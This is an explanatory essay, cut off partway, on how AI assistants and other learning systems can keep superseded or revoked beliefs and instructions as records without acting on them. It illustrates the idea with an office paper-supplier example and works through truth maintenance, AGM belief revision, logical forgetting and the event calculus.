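# How learning systems can keep superseded beliefs as a record without acting on them

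## What it means to keep a belief without acting on it

A system that learns over time, whether a person, a database or an AI program, collects facts and instructions that later stop applying but are often still worth remembering. Since at least the late 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have studied how such a system can keep this information without acting on it. The problem has become a practical one for AI assistants that keep notes on their users for months.

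A record is a stored fact or instruction, together with any information the system has about its source and date. A record has authority if the system may use it to draw conclusions about the present or to decide how to act now. A system can keep a record that has lost its authority.

Suppose an office assistant program answers staff questions and orders supplies. On 1 March it records that the office buys its paper from Arden. Arden takes orders until noon, so the program also records that paper orders close at noon. The same day, the office manager tells it that, until 30 June, it must send any order over £500 to a colleague, Priya, for approval. On 10 May the office switches from Arden to Brook for its paper.

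From then on the Arden record is superseded, which means it stays in the store but a newer record has replaced it as the answer to who supplies the paper. The instruction about Priya stands. Nobody has contradicted the noon deadline, and Brook may also close at noon, but the assistant has lost its only reason to believe it. If the assistant keeps relying on it, the note is stale, meaning no longer current but still treated as current. The note's provenance, the link back to the evidence it came from, does not show that the note is stale. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that this link stays correct even after the record it points to has been superseded.

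Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, give a calendar example of the same pattern. A user is free on Friday afternoon, so the program concludes that a 3pm review is feasible. The user then mentions a Friday-afternoon flight. The flight contradicts the first belief but not the second, so a program that revises only what a new message contradicts can still book the meeting. Their system looks for such conclusions by testing the counterfactual, whether the conclusion would still hold if its premise no longer did and all other evidence stayed the same. The noon deadline would fail this test and be marked "needs-recompute". If the assistant had also read Brook's terms and found noon there, the note would keep its authority, now on the basis of those terms.

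### How a record loses its authority

The switch to Brook is a change in the world. "Arden supplied our paper in April" is still true in June, so the system should keep that fact with its dates. A fact's valid time is the period in which it held, and its record time is the period in which the system had it on record. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) gives each stored value a start and an end. In the paper's worked example, a service runs on the database PostgreSQL 14 from day 1 and on PostgreSQL 16 from day 9. On day 10, a question about the present gets version 16, and a question about day 6 gets version 14.

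People do not always announce such changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from cases where they don't. In one, a user who lived in Seattle later talks about arranging utilities for a flat in Portland, but never mentions having moved. The prompt in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) allows a fact to be retired only when it has been explicitly superseded or expired. That rule would stop the assistant from dropping Arden over a stray remark, but it would also keep Seattle on record as the user's current home.

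Now suppose that the office had bought from Brook all along, and that the assistant had misread a letterhead on 1 March. The correction on 10 May gives the same present answer but a different past, because Arden was not the supplier in April. The record should still show that the assistant had Arden listed for ten weeks and acted accordingly. Logicians call a change of supplier an update and the correction of a mistake a revision. A store with one date per event cannot distinguish the two. Islam and colleagues assume that a value became true when someone stated it, so under their rules the correction would look like a change of supplier on 10 May, and the answer for April would still be Arden. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) separates superseded records, which remain evidence about the past, from rejected claims, which the system never accepted. The misread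 letterhead fits neither description well, since the assistant accepted it and it was false.

An instruction ends when someone entitled to withdraw it does so, not by turning out to be false. For example, the office manager might write on 20 May that orders no longer need Priya's approval. This revokes the instruction, and nothing has to replace it. The log should still keep the instruction's text, who gave it, who withdrew it and when, because a £700 order placed without Priya's approval on 15 May was still a breach. A marker called a tombstone keeps the withdrawn record in the log and shows that it is no longer binding.

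A source's authority to make a change matters as much as the date. An email from a Brook salesman saying that approval is unnecessary does not revoke the approval requirement, however recent the email is. LEDGER addresses the related problem of reliability by ranking sources, so that a document cannot override what the user said. It keeps the losing value in a list of disputes for audit. LEDGER acknowledges that, under this rule, a newer and correct document loses to an older statement by the user.

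The approval rule expires on 1 July unless someone revokes it earlier. No message announces this, so a program that revises its memory only when it reads something new will miss the date. The program has to check whether the rule has expired each time it is about to use it. It should keep the rule and its expiry date after 1 July, since anyone who reviews June's orders will need them.

A £300 order in April leaves the rule dormant because it doesn't meet the rule's condition. The next order may meet it, so the assistant must keep the whole rule ready to use. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) proposes marking old memories as active, replaced, contradicted or historical-only, but a dormant rule fits none of these well. If "active" means "apply this", the assistant will bother Priya about the £300 order. Marking the rule historical-only would stop the assistant from applying it to a later £700 order. Wang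 and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the time limit and the condition as separate fields beside the record's status.

### Where an AI system keeps its records

Many current assistants run on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, of which there are often billions. These weights hold all the information the model has before a conversation starts.

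In its basic form, a language model carries nothing over from one request to the next. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls it a "stateless inference engine". The text it can take in at one time is its context window, which Foster compares to a limited working memory. An agent embeds the model in a loop that lets it use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. Agent memory is the store that persists between those steps and between conversations, and the agent fetches notes from it to place in the context window. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides the life of this store into the formation, evolution and retrieval of memories, and contrasts the store with knowledge fixed in a model's parameters.

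Arden can therefore be stored in several places at once. A workshop at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), *Context Beyond the Window* (2026), mainly distinguishes information that a model receives when it runs from information that it holds in its weights. These places need different treatment. A row in a memory store is easy to change, but a message already in the context window stays there when a later message corrects it, and the weights contain no row for Arden that anyone could cross out.

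### Four requests

Supersession, deletion and unlearning are three ways to handle an old record, and each should stop the assistant from ordering paper from Arden. Deletion removes a record from a store so that nobody can read it there. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. The three methods produce different results for four kinds of request.

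| Request | Arden superseded | Arden deleted | Arden unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present question: who is our supplier? | Brook | Brook | Brook, if another source names Brook |
| Historical question: who was it in April? | Arden | No answer available | No answer, as from a model that never met the name |
| Stale-premise question: since we use Arden, when do orders close? | The supplier is now Brook; its closing time needs checking | The supplier is Brook; nothing confirms that it was ever Arden | An objection only if another source names Brook |
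| Action: order more paper | Order from Brook | Order from Brook | Order from Brook, if another source names Brook |

The historical question most clearly separates supersession from the other two. Islam and colleagues make the same distinction in LEDGER, which uses a superseded value only to answer questions about earlier dates and does not use a deleted value in any answer.

Forgetting a superseded fact has a hidden drawback when a user asks a stale-premise question, one that takes the old fact for granted. An assistant that remembers Arden can say when the office left and why the noon deadline no longer follows. An assistant with no record of Arden or Brook has no grounds to object and may well accept the user's premise.

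*PACMI* (2026), a study of outdated memories in language-model agents, counts a premise as resisted only when the answer openly corrects or rejects it. An assistant that gave Brook's closing time without correcting the user's mention of Arden would fail. This seems right, because the user would still think Arden was current and might telephone them. The scoring rules penalise presenting an outdated memory as current, but not using it as evidence about the past.

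Chao and colleagues test three of the four requests. In their example, a user who used to cycle to work has broken a leg. The first query is whether the user still commutes by bicycle, the second is a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and the third is simply a request for a commute plan for the week. Models often found the updated evidence but failed to act on it, so success with the first query is weak evidence of success with the third. Wang and colleagues add historical questions and check every type of request for outdated assumptions. "Order more paper from Arden, as usual", for example, is a request for action that also contains a stale premise.

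### The two-histories test and its limit

A strict test follows from the table. Suppose two offices have histories that differ only in who supplied their paper until 10 May, which was Arden for the first and Calder for the second. Both now buy from Brook. Their assistants should place identical orders when told to order paper, but give different answers when asked who supplied it in April.

Let h(v) be the history in which the superseded value is v, and let P(a | q, h(v)) be the probability that the assistant gives response a to request q after that history. For a request about the present, P(a | q, h(Arden)) should equal P(a | q, h(Calder)) for every response a. For a historical question, the assistant should answer with the v from its history. The test compares probabilities because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one pair of matching replies is weak evidence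 that the probabilities are equal.

Each half of the test rules out a different shortcut. An assistant that erased its old supplier would pass the first half but fail the second, and one that never registered the switch would fail the first but pass the second. The first half also detects leftover effects of the old belief. If Calder's orders closed at three, an assistant that placed the Brook order by noon in one history and waited until three in the other would fail, even though it chose the right supplier both times.

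*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence in a similar way, by removing information. It takes a model's answer given all the information, then withholds one piece and samples four more answers to check whether the original answer depended on that piece. For superseded records, swapping the record is a cleaner test than removing it, since removing the Arden record may also remove the evidence that anything changed.

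In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) ran a test on eight language models that closely resembles the two-histories test, but varies whether a value is still current instead of varying the value itself. They built 214 matched pairs of dialogues per model. Both dialogues in a pair contain the same value in the same position, and a closing cue either leaves it current or replaces it. Dokme and Heck then hid the value from the model and measured how far the model's preference for it over its rival fell. The average fall was 14.66 units of log-probability when the value was current and 6.31 when it was superseded, so the update weakened the old value's influence without removing it. However, as they note, hiding the only mention of a value would lower its odds in either case, and a shift in preference need not change the final choice. The models were also fairly small, the largest in the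 70-billion-parameter class.

But the test is too strict if it is applied to every present action. Suppose the office never paid its paper supplier for April. If told to settle outstanding bills, the assistant should pay Arden in the first history and Calder in the second. The superseded value should affect this action because the payment depends on who supplied the paper in April, and the switch to Brook didn't change that. So the first half of the test holds only for requests whose correct response depends on who the supplier is now. The assistant should not use the record to conclude that Arden is the supplier, that paper orders should go to Arden, or that those orders close at noon, but the record may still influence other conclusions.

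A superseded belief sometimes keeps influencing a system's answers when no true statement about the past would justify that influence. *MemSyco-Bench* reports a case in which a user asked an agent for resources on Indian classical music theory. The agent recognised this newer interest and recommended suitable resources, but it still tied its answer to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms, which remained as a faint cue.

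### Stored memory and operative context

*Operative Contexts*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes stored memory from operative context, which it defines as "the information that actually guides an agent's behavior". When the assistant orders paper, the Arden record should be in stored memory but not in the operative context, whereas it should be in both when the assistant settles bills.

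Operative context is whatever guides a model's behaviour, which can differ from what is in its context window. The window can contain a message about Arden that has no effect on the order, and the order can also depend on a habit in the weights that appears nowhere in the window. Tests therefore have to compare behaviour, because inspecting the text a model received is not enough to establish what guided it.

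Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, design a program around the same separation. It keeps every observation in an archive and selects evidence from it afresh for each question. If a user has changed jobs, the program leaves out the old employer when the question is about the present one and includes it when the question is about the past. The program doesn't exclude a fact just because it is old, since an older fact about where the new employer is located may be needed for the answer. A new value displaces an old one only when both fill the same slot, defined by subject, relation and scope. In the office, a February note that Brook delivers on Tuesdays would become more important on 10 May.

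*Operative Contexts* is mainly concerned with what it calls "silent contextual misalignment", in which an agent acts on an unsuitable operative context and users cannot see the mismatch. The noon deadline is probably an example. "I've missed today's cut-off, so the paper will come on Thursday" sounds like a report of fact, and the office manager cannot tell from it that the cut-off was Arden's. As a remedy, *Operative Contexts* proposes "contextual inspectability", which means that users should be able to see which remembered information is guiding the agent and contest it.

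### When to erase and when to keep

Erasing the record of Arden would end its influence on the assistant, but it would also make it hard to check what the assistant did in April. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, use the term soft revocation for marking a contradicted fact invalid but keeping it. The usual reasons they give are that it supports audits and questions about a given date, and avoids losing data through destructive updates. Explaining why the assistant turned away a request at two o'clock on 3 April requires a record of Arden's noon deadline.

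Updates can also be mistaken. Perhaps the message of 10 May was about printer toner and the office never left Arden. An assistant that kept the old record can restore it. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports a worse case from its own trials, in which a program filed a permanent allergy in a slot for the person's current state of health, and a passing cold superseded it. The update worked as designed, but the allergy was in the wrong slot. Keeping the superseded record makes it possible to correct such an error.

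Keeping a superseded belief has its own risk, because marking it as superseded does nothing unless some part of the system acts on the mark. Shen and colleagues tested five agent-memory systems and found that none enforced revocation in every case.

Erasure is the right remedy when the harm comes from anyone reading the record, whatever its status. If an employee asks the assistant to forget a medical reason for an absence, labeling the reason "superseded" does not protect them, because the assistant could still disclose it when asked about the past. The same is true of dangerous knowledge, since a working recipe for a nerve agent is just as useful to a poisoner when it is labeled "superseded".

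Deletion has to cover more than the stored record. In the experiments of *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting only that record changed nothing, and the value survived in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and caches. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) has the store track which summaries and reflections came from which memory, so that a deletion can follow those links. Even then, Foster observes, the forgotten information may already have shaped current plans and commitments. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that a request to forget changed nothing in most memory systems, while one system, LangMem running on GPT-5.6-Luna, also deleted facts that no request had targeted, such as the user's street address.

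The two-histories test can also be applied to deletion. If the office asks the assistant to forget its former supplier, all four requests, including the question about April, should get the same response whether that supplier was Arden or Calder. LEDGER replaces a deleted value with a marker that, unlike a tombstone in the sense above, records the deletion but not the content. The marker passes the test because the reply "deleted at the user's request" is the same for Arden and Calder. It would fail a comparison with a history in which nobody had named a supplier, because it reveals that something was deleted.

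## Formal theories of withdrawing a belief without erasing it

A program can keep a withdrawn belief without acting on it if it stores the reasons for each belief and uses only the beliefs whose reasons still hold. The computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program of this kind in 1979 and called it a truth maintenance system. Doyle (1983) switched to "reason maintenance", which he considered "a less deceptive name". The new name fits better because the program checks only whether the stored reasons support a belief, not whether the belief is true.

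### Doyle's truth maintenance system

The truth maintenance system works alongside a problem solver, a program that does the reasoning and reports each inference it makes. The system stores a node for every statement and a justification for every inference. A node is IN if the program currently believes the statement and OUT if it does not.

The usual form of justification has two lists of nodes, an IN-list and an OUT-list. It is valid when every node on its IN-list is IN and every node on its OUT-list is OUT. A node is IN when at least one of its justifications is valid. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid, which is how the system stores a premise. The OUT-list lets a program believe something because it has no evidence against it. For example, the office assistant can go on believing that Arden supplies the paper as long as it has no reason to think that the office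 has left Arden.

The table shows the Arden example as a network. The last column covers the case where the office manager later explains that the 10 May message was about printer toner, so the office never stopped buying paper from Arden.

| Node | IN-list | OUT-list | 1 March | 10 May | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March message (names Arden) | empty | empty | IN | IN | IN |
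| Arden's hours (orders until noon) | empty | empty | IN | IN | IN |
| May message (reports a switch to Brook) | empty | empty | not stored | IN | IN |
| Toner (the May message was about toner) | empty, once explained | empty, once explained | not stored | OUT | IN |
| Left Arden | May message | Toner | OUT | IN | OUT |
| Brook supplies | May message | Toner | not stored | IN | OUT |
| Arden supplies | March message | Left Arden | IN | OUT | IN |
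| Noon deadline (paper orders close at noon) | Arden supplies, Arden's hours | empty | IN | OUT | IN |

On 10 May the problem solver stores the May message and reports it as a reason to believe that the office has left Arden. The justification is valid, because the May message is IN and "Toner" is OUT, so "Left Arden" comes IN. The system then follows the stored links forward and collects every node whose status might depend on the change, here "Arden supplies" and "Noon deadline". It clears their statuses and works them out again. "Arden supplies" goes OUT, because its only justification requires "Left Arden" to be OUT. "Noon deadline" then goes OUT without anyone having to contradict or consider it, because its justification requires "Arden supplies" to be IN.

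The deadline stays in the network with its justification. When the manager explains about the toner, "Left Arden" goes OUT and the same procedure brings "Arden supplies" and "Noon deadline" back IN. The assistant doesn't have to read Arden's terms again or repeat the inference.

A node that is OUT is not necessarily false. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, stresses the difference between not believing a statement and believing its negation. After 10 May the assistant has no support for either "paper orders close at noon" or "paper orders do not close at noon". If it found the noon deadline in Brook's terms too, the deadline would have a second justification and come back IN.

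The system also has to prevent beliefs from staying IN only because they support each other. Suppose the assistant infers from the deadline that staff should order by half past eleven, and later infers the deadline from its own advice. After the switch, each statement would still have a valid justification as long as the other stayed IN. Doyle's system requires well-founded support, a chain of reasons that never loops back on itself, so both statements go OUT.

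The network above avoids a contradiction because it already links the May message to "Left Arden". Without that link, both suppliers would be IN, and the problem solver would have to mark the pair as contradictory. Doyle's system would then look for the assumptions behind the contradiction, where an assumption is a node that is IN partly because some other node is OUT. It picks one assumption as the culprit and pushes it OUT by adding a justification for a node on its OUT-list. This procedure, called dependency-directed backtracking, could drop Arden by concluding that the office has left, or drop Brook by concluding that the May message was about toner. It doesn't favour the later message, so a designer who wants newer statements to take precedence has to add that rule.

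Restoration also brings back only what the problem solver had already worked out. If the switch interrupted the assistant halfway through calculating Arden's delivery dates, restoring "Arden supplies" brings back the finished dates but not the rest. De Kleer discusses four ways to finish interrupted work without repeating the whole calculation and finds none of them completely general.

The network is even weaker on historical questions. Each node records only its current status. The March message stays IN, so the assistant can report what it learned on 1 March, but the network no longer shows that the assistant was working to a noon deadline in April. De Kleer objects that the system has no useful notion of an overall state and so no way to return to an earlier one. Some programmers saved snapshots of every status and reloaded them, but a program could not easily transfer what it had learned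 in one snapshot to another.

### De Kleer's labels

De Kleer's alternative stores each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. He calls each set an environment and all of a belief's environments its label. A belief holds when the assumptions in use include every assumption in at least one of its environments.

Let A be the assumption that Arden is the supplier, B that Brook is, and S that the assistant's notes on Arden's terms are accurate. The label of "paper orders close at noon" is {{A, S}}. In April the assistant works with A and S, so the deadline holds. From 10 May it works with B and S, and {A, S} is not a subset of {B, S}, so the deadline no longer holds. The label hasn't changed, so the assistant can still find out what followed in April by running the same subset test against {A, S}.

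The system computes labels from the justifications that the problem solver supplies. Suppose that Brook's terms also give noon, and let T be the assumption that those terms are accurate. The deadline's label becomes {{A, S}, {B, T}}. Suppose also that delivery is free, according to Arden's terms in one case and to a Brook salesman in the other, and let V be the assumption that the salesman is reliable. The label of "delivery is free" is then {{A, S}, {B, V}}. The assistant concludes that an order placed by noon arrives free of charge. To label this conclusion, the system takes one environment from each premise, in every combination, and merges them:

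- {A, S} with {A, S} gives {A, S}.
- {A, S} with {B, V} gives {A, B, S, V}.
- {B, T} with {A, S} gives {A, B, S, T}.
- {B, T} with {B, V} gives {B, T, V}.

The office has one paper supplier, so A and B cannot both hold. This makes {A, B} a nogood, de Kleer's term for a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction. The system discards every environment that contains a nogood, which leaves {{A, S}, {B, T, V}}. It would also discard any environment that contained a smaller one from the same label, since the smaller one already covers it. This prevents the assistant from combining Arden's deadline with Brook's free delivery, an easy mistake when a store holds both suppliers' terms.

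An empty label means that a belief holds in no known consistent environment. De Kleer insists that the system keep such a belief, because a later justification may give it a consistent environment.

De Kleer's method of retraction needs care when the withdrawn belief was once true. To retract an inference, the problem solver declares an extra assumption attached to that inference contradictory. De Kleer considers this the only reasonable method, since removing a justification directly can force the system to recompute every label. But declaring A contradictory makes {A} a nogood, and the system then removes every environment containing A from every label. The assistant could no longer work out what followed in April. It also could not easily recover if the message turned out to be about toner, because a statement that the system has classed as false stays false. This method suits a letterhead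 that the assistant is sure it misread. For a change of supplier, the assistant should keep A consistent and stop using it.

The labels contain no dates, so the assistant also needs a record that A was in use from 1 March to 10 May. The method can also require a lot of computation, because n assumptions give 2ⁿ possible environments. De Kleer reports that the system remains practical with 1,000 assumptions, because most environments contain some small contradiction and the system never has to examine them. He designed it for tasks that require every solution, and it needs extra control when only one is required, as is mostly the case for an office that buys from one supplier at a time.

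### Belief sets and the recovery postulate

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), modeled beliefs without the reasons for them. Their theory, usually called AGM after their initials, represents a believer by a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as what a person is committed to believing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*.

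AGM has three operations on a belief set K. Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), where Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and as much else as necessary to stop the remainder from implying p. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the result consistent. It can be done by contracting by the negation of p and then expanding by p: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

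Six basic postulates govern contraction:

- Closure: K ÷ p contains all its own consequences.
- Success: K ÷ p does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: K ÷ p contains nothing that was not in K.
- Vacuity: if K did not imply p, nothing changes.
- Extensionality: contracting by logically equivalent sentences gives the same result.
- Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so removing p and adding it back restores every original belief.

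These leave a lot open. Let a be "Arden is the supplier" and n be "paper orders close at noon". Suppose the assistant believes a and "if a, then n", and therefore n. To contract by a, AGM looks at the largest subsets of K that do not imply a. If a and n are the only atomic sentences in the language, there are two such subsets. One contains everything that follows from n, and the other contains everything that follows from "a if and only if n". A selection function chooses one or both, and the contraction keeps what the chosen subsets have in common. The assistant then adds "not a".

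| Subsets chosen | What the contraction keeps | Deadline after adding "not a" |
|---|---|---|
| The one with n | n | Orders close at noon |
| The one with "a if and only if n" | a if and only if n | Orders do not close at noon |
| Both | If a, then n | Open |

All three results satisfy the postulates. The first keeps a stale deadline, and the second makes the assistant believe a denial without evidence. Only the third is right, but nothing in K identifies it, because K doesn't record that n rested on a. AGM theorists usually guide the choice by epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by their value in inquiry, in which a law of nature normally ranks above a single fact. The ordering can be set up to give the third result, but someone has to supply it.

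Recovery has attracted the most criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source says that she had one. The reader should now believe only that she had a child, but Recovery also restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter.

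The reason is that contraction by this method always leaves a residue. If q is in K, then so is "if p, then q". Suppose that one of the largest subsets not implying p left this conditional out. Adding it would make the subset imply p, since otherwise the subset was not as large as possible. So the subset would already imply "if (if p, then q), then p", which is logically equivalent to p, and this contradicts the assumption that the subset doesn't imply p. Every such subset therefore contains "if p, then q", and so does the intersection of the chosen subsets. The reader who gives up "Cleopatra had a child" still believes "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", even though the only basis for that belief was the novel.

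A truth maintenance system handles the case correctly. The node for "Cleopatra had a son" depends on the book's reliability, so the new source doesn't affect it and brings IN only "Cleopatra had a child", by a separate justification. Within the AGM tradition, theories that use a belief base also avoid Recovery. A belief base is a set of sentences not closed under consequence, so it can list "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter" without listing the conditionals that follow from them. After contraction removes both sentences, the base contains nothing that would let the new source restore them.

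Closed belief sets have proved harder to repair. An operation called severe withdrawal does not satisfy Recovery, but of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without losing the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal doesn't allow this.

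AGM has no counterpart to an OUT node. By Inclusion and Success, contraction returns a smaller set without p, and the next operation uses only that set and the next input. If an assistant that once used Arden and one that once used Calder reach the same belief set, they will behave identically from then on, even when asked about April. They fail the historical half of the two-histories test because the theory does not explicitly represent time.

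The assistant can answer the question about April if it adds a new belief, such as "I had Arden on record as the supplier until 10 May". This sentence is about the past and is consistent with Brook being the supplier now, so a sensible contraction keeps it. The date is essential because an undated "I believe that Arden is the supplier" neither implies a nor follows from it. Contracting by a could therefore leave the undated sentence in the set, where it would now be false.

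### Update and revision

The misread letterhead calls for a revision and the switch to Brook calls for an update, and AGM's postulates fit revisions better. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed why in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). Revision in their sense covers any new information about an unchanged world, not only corrections. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe updates, such as recording a 5% rise in an employee's salary.

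The same sentence can require different results in the two cases. Suppose the assistant knows that the office has an open account with exactly one of two suppliers, Arden or Calder, but not which one. It then learns that the Arden account is open.

If the manager has looked in the files and found the Arden account open, the assistant should conclude that the Calder account is closed. This is a revision, because the world hasn't changed and the new information shows which of the two possibilities was true all along.

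Suppose instead that the manager made sure today that the Arden account is open, opening it if necessary. This is an update, and the assistant should draw no conclusion about the Calder account from it. If Arden's was already the open account, nothing has changed, but if Calder's was, both are now open.

Revision keeps the situations in which the new sentence is true that are closest to the old beliefs taken together, where distance is the number of facts that differ. "Arden open, Calder closed" is at distance zero, since the assistant already thought it possible. "Both open" is at distance one, so revision discards it. Update moves each old possibility separately to the nearest situation in which the new sentence is true. "Arden open, Calder closed" stays where it is. "Calder open, Arden closed" moves to "both open", which changes one fact, rather than to "Arden open, Calder closed", which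 changes two, so update keeps both outcomes.

The result breaks an AGM postulate for revision, under which a new sentence that doesn't contradict the belief set is simply added to it. Adding "the Arden account is open" to the assistant's original beliefs would imply that the Calder account is closed. That conclusion may be false after an update.

A system that treats every message as a revision will sometimes rule out real possibilities, and will change its beliefs about the past when only the present has changed. An update carries every old possibility forward, so a system that treats every message as an update could never learn from a new message that an earlier belief was wrong at the time. *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994) shows that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

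It is often unclear from the message alone which operation to use. "Our paper supplier is Brook" could announce a change of supplier or correct a mistake. Neither operation keeps the earlier beliefs, since each returns only a new belief set. A store that has to answer historical questions must therefore keep the old record and note which operation replaced it.

### Logical forgetting

AGM contraction withdraws a belief but leaves the believer able to discuss it. In 1994, Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter gave a logical account of forgetting, a more thorough operation that removes all of a theory's information about a given fact and is the formal counterpart of deletion. *Forgetting in answer set programming*, a survey, traces the idea to George Boole's 1854 work on eliminating terms from an argument. It says forgetting can be used to carry out a court order to eliminate illegally acquired information,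 or to honour a person's right to have private data removed.

To forget p in a theory T, write out T once with p replaced by "true" and once with p replaced by "false", and join the two versions with "or":

forget(T, p) = T[p/true] ∨ T[p/false]

The new theory no longer mentions p. The key assumption, according to Delgrande (2017), is that the theory becomes weaker but should still entail the same sentences irrelevant to the forgotten items.

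Suppose that the assistant's theory has three sentences:

- The March letter names Arden (m).
- If the letter names Arden, then Arden is the supplier (m → a).
- If Arden is the supplier, then paper orders close at noon (a → n).

Replacing a with "true" makes the second sentence trivial and turns the third into n, which leaves "m and n". Replacing a with "false" makes the third sentence trivial and turns the second into "not m". This contradicts the first sentence, so the whole version is false. Joining the two with "or" gives:

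(m ∧ n) ∨ false = m ∧ n

The assistant has forgotten that Arden is the supplier but still believes the deadline is noon. This is correct by the definition, because n followed from the original theory and doesn't mention a. In Doyle's network, by contrast, withdrawing the premise also withdraws the deadline. Forgetting also erased the link between the two, so the assistant can no longer tell that the deadline came from Arden.

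The letter also survives, and anyone who knows what such letters normally mean can infer the supplier from it. To erase the relationship with Arden, the assistant would have to forget m too.

Forgetting, unlike contraction, can leave an assistant without grounds for objecting to a stale premise. Suppose an office stops using Arden as its supplier, and its assistant revises its beliefs to include "Arden is not the supplier". If the assistant then forgets the proposition "Arden is the supplier", it also loses the denial, which it would need to object to a request that assumes Arden is still the supplier.

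### Harman's objection

Truth maintenance gives the right answer about the noon deadline because it records the justification for believing in that deadline. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people do not keep such records and should not try to. The contrary view, which he called the foundations theory, requires a person to give up any belief they no longer associate with an adequate justification. He preferred the coherence theory, which holds that a belief needs no continuing justification and that a person should drop it only for a positive reason.

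Harman gives the example of Karen, a student who receives an aptitude test report indicating a talent for science and music but not for history or philosophy. She has done well in history and poorly in music, so she concludes that the history course must have been easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music. Days later she learns that the report was wrong. If she no longer remembers that her view of the history course came from the report, Harman thinks she may reasonably keep it. The foundations theory would require her to abandon it, along with most of what she knows, because people have forgotten where they learned nearly everything.

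Harman also thought that minds have limited room and that people should avoid cluttering them with trivia, including the grounds of every past conclusion. But he accepted that people should drop a belief when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. If Karen remembered the connection, she would have to reconsider the history course. Harman's position therefore does not excuse an assistant that has the Arden note linked to the noon deadline and ignores the link, but it does explain why an assistant should not discard every fact whose source it has lost.

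In a 1992 paper comparing the two theories, Doyle replied mainly to Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of AGM, who had argued that tracking reasons takes too much computation and conflicts with how people behave. Doyle answered that the two approaches are closer than their supporters thought, since a program that tracks reasons can also aim to change as few beliefs as possible. He argued that recording reasons is the most direct way to implement a coherence theory on a computer. He also pointed out that AGM needs an entrenchment ordering, and that maintaining one detailed enough to show which beliefs depend on which others would take at least as much computation as maintaining the reasons themselves.

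Doyle's point about cost seems right for the noon deadline. In the AGM example above, an assistant could reach the correct result only with an ordering that tied the deadline to Arden, and that ordering would record the reason in another form. Harman's point about clutter matters less for a machine with ample storage than for a person. His observation that people lose track of their reasons is still relevant, because a program can lose track of its reasons too.

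### Missing and excessive links

A truth maintenance system works only from the inferences that the problem solver reports. It does not interpret the wording of statements, so it cannot detect that a noon deadline might be connected to Arden. If the assistant saves "paper orders close at noon" as a plain note, the system stores it as a premise, and a change of supplier will never change its label to OUT.

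Decisions can go unrecorded as easily as beliefs. Suppose the assistant sets a daily reminder for half past eleven because of the deadline but doesn't report the link between the two. When the deadline goes OUT on 10 May, the reminder keeps ringing. De Kleer attributes much of the trouble with earlier systems to problem solvers that checked the status of a belief when deciding what to do next, without reporting that they had done so. He proposes a strict protocol in which the problem solver reports every such decision.

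Recording too many links can make a system withdraw sound beliefs. If an assistant listed a whole morning's conversation as the basis for each conclusion it drew from it, it would lose all of those conclusions when one remark proved wrong. It would also withdraw a sound belief if it had failed to record a second, independent reason for it. This problem is harder for PACMI, which applies truth maintenance to memories written in ordinary language, because nobody writes out the justifications in advance.

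## Formal ways to represent expired, conditional and repealed instructions

A truth maintenance system changes a belief's status only when it receives a report, so it would keep the rule about sending orders to Priya active after the rule expires on 30 June. To stop applying the rule on time, the assistant needs a representation that includes dates.

### Events that start and end an instruction

The event calculus is a logic for working out what holds at a given time from a list of events. Kowalski and Sergot (1986), in *A logic-based calculus of events*, introduced it, and its main intended uses, according to Kowalski, were database updates and the representation of discourse. Something holds at a time if an earlier event started it and no event has ended it since. In a simplified form, where f is the thing that holds, e and e′ are events and the t's are times:

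HoldsAt(f, t) ← Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, f) ∧ t₁ < t ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t)

Clipped(t₁, f, t) ← Happens(e′, t₂) ∧ Terminates(e′, f) ∧ t₁ < t₂ < t

The arrow means "if", and "clipped" means that some event ended f between t₁ and t.

Let f be "the approval rule stands". The office manager's message on the morning of 1 March initiates f. The message also gives an end date, so the assistant can immediately enter a second event, the end of the day on 30 June, which terminates f.

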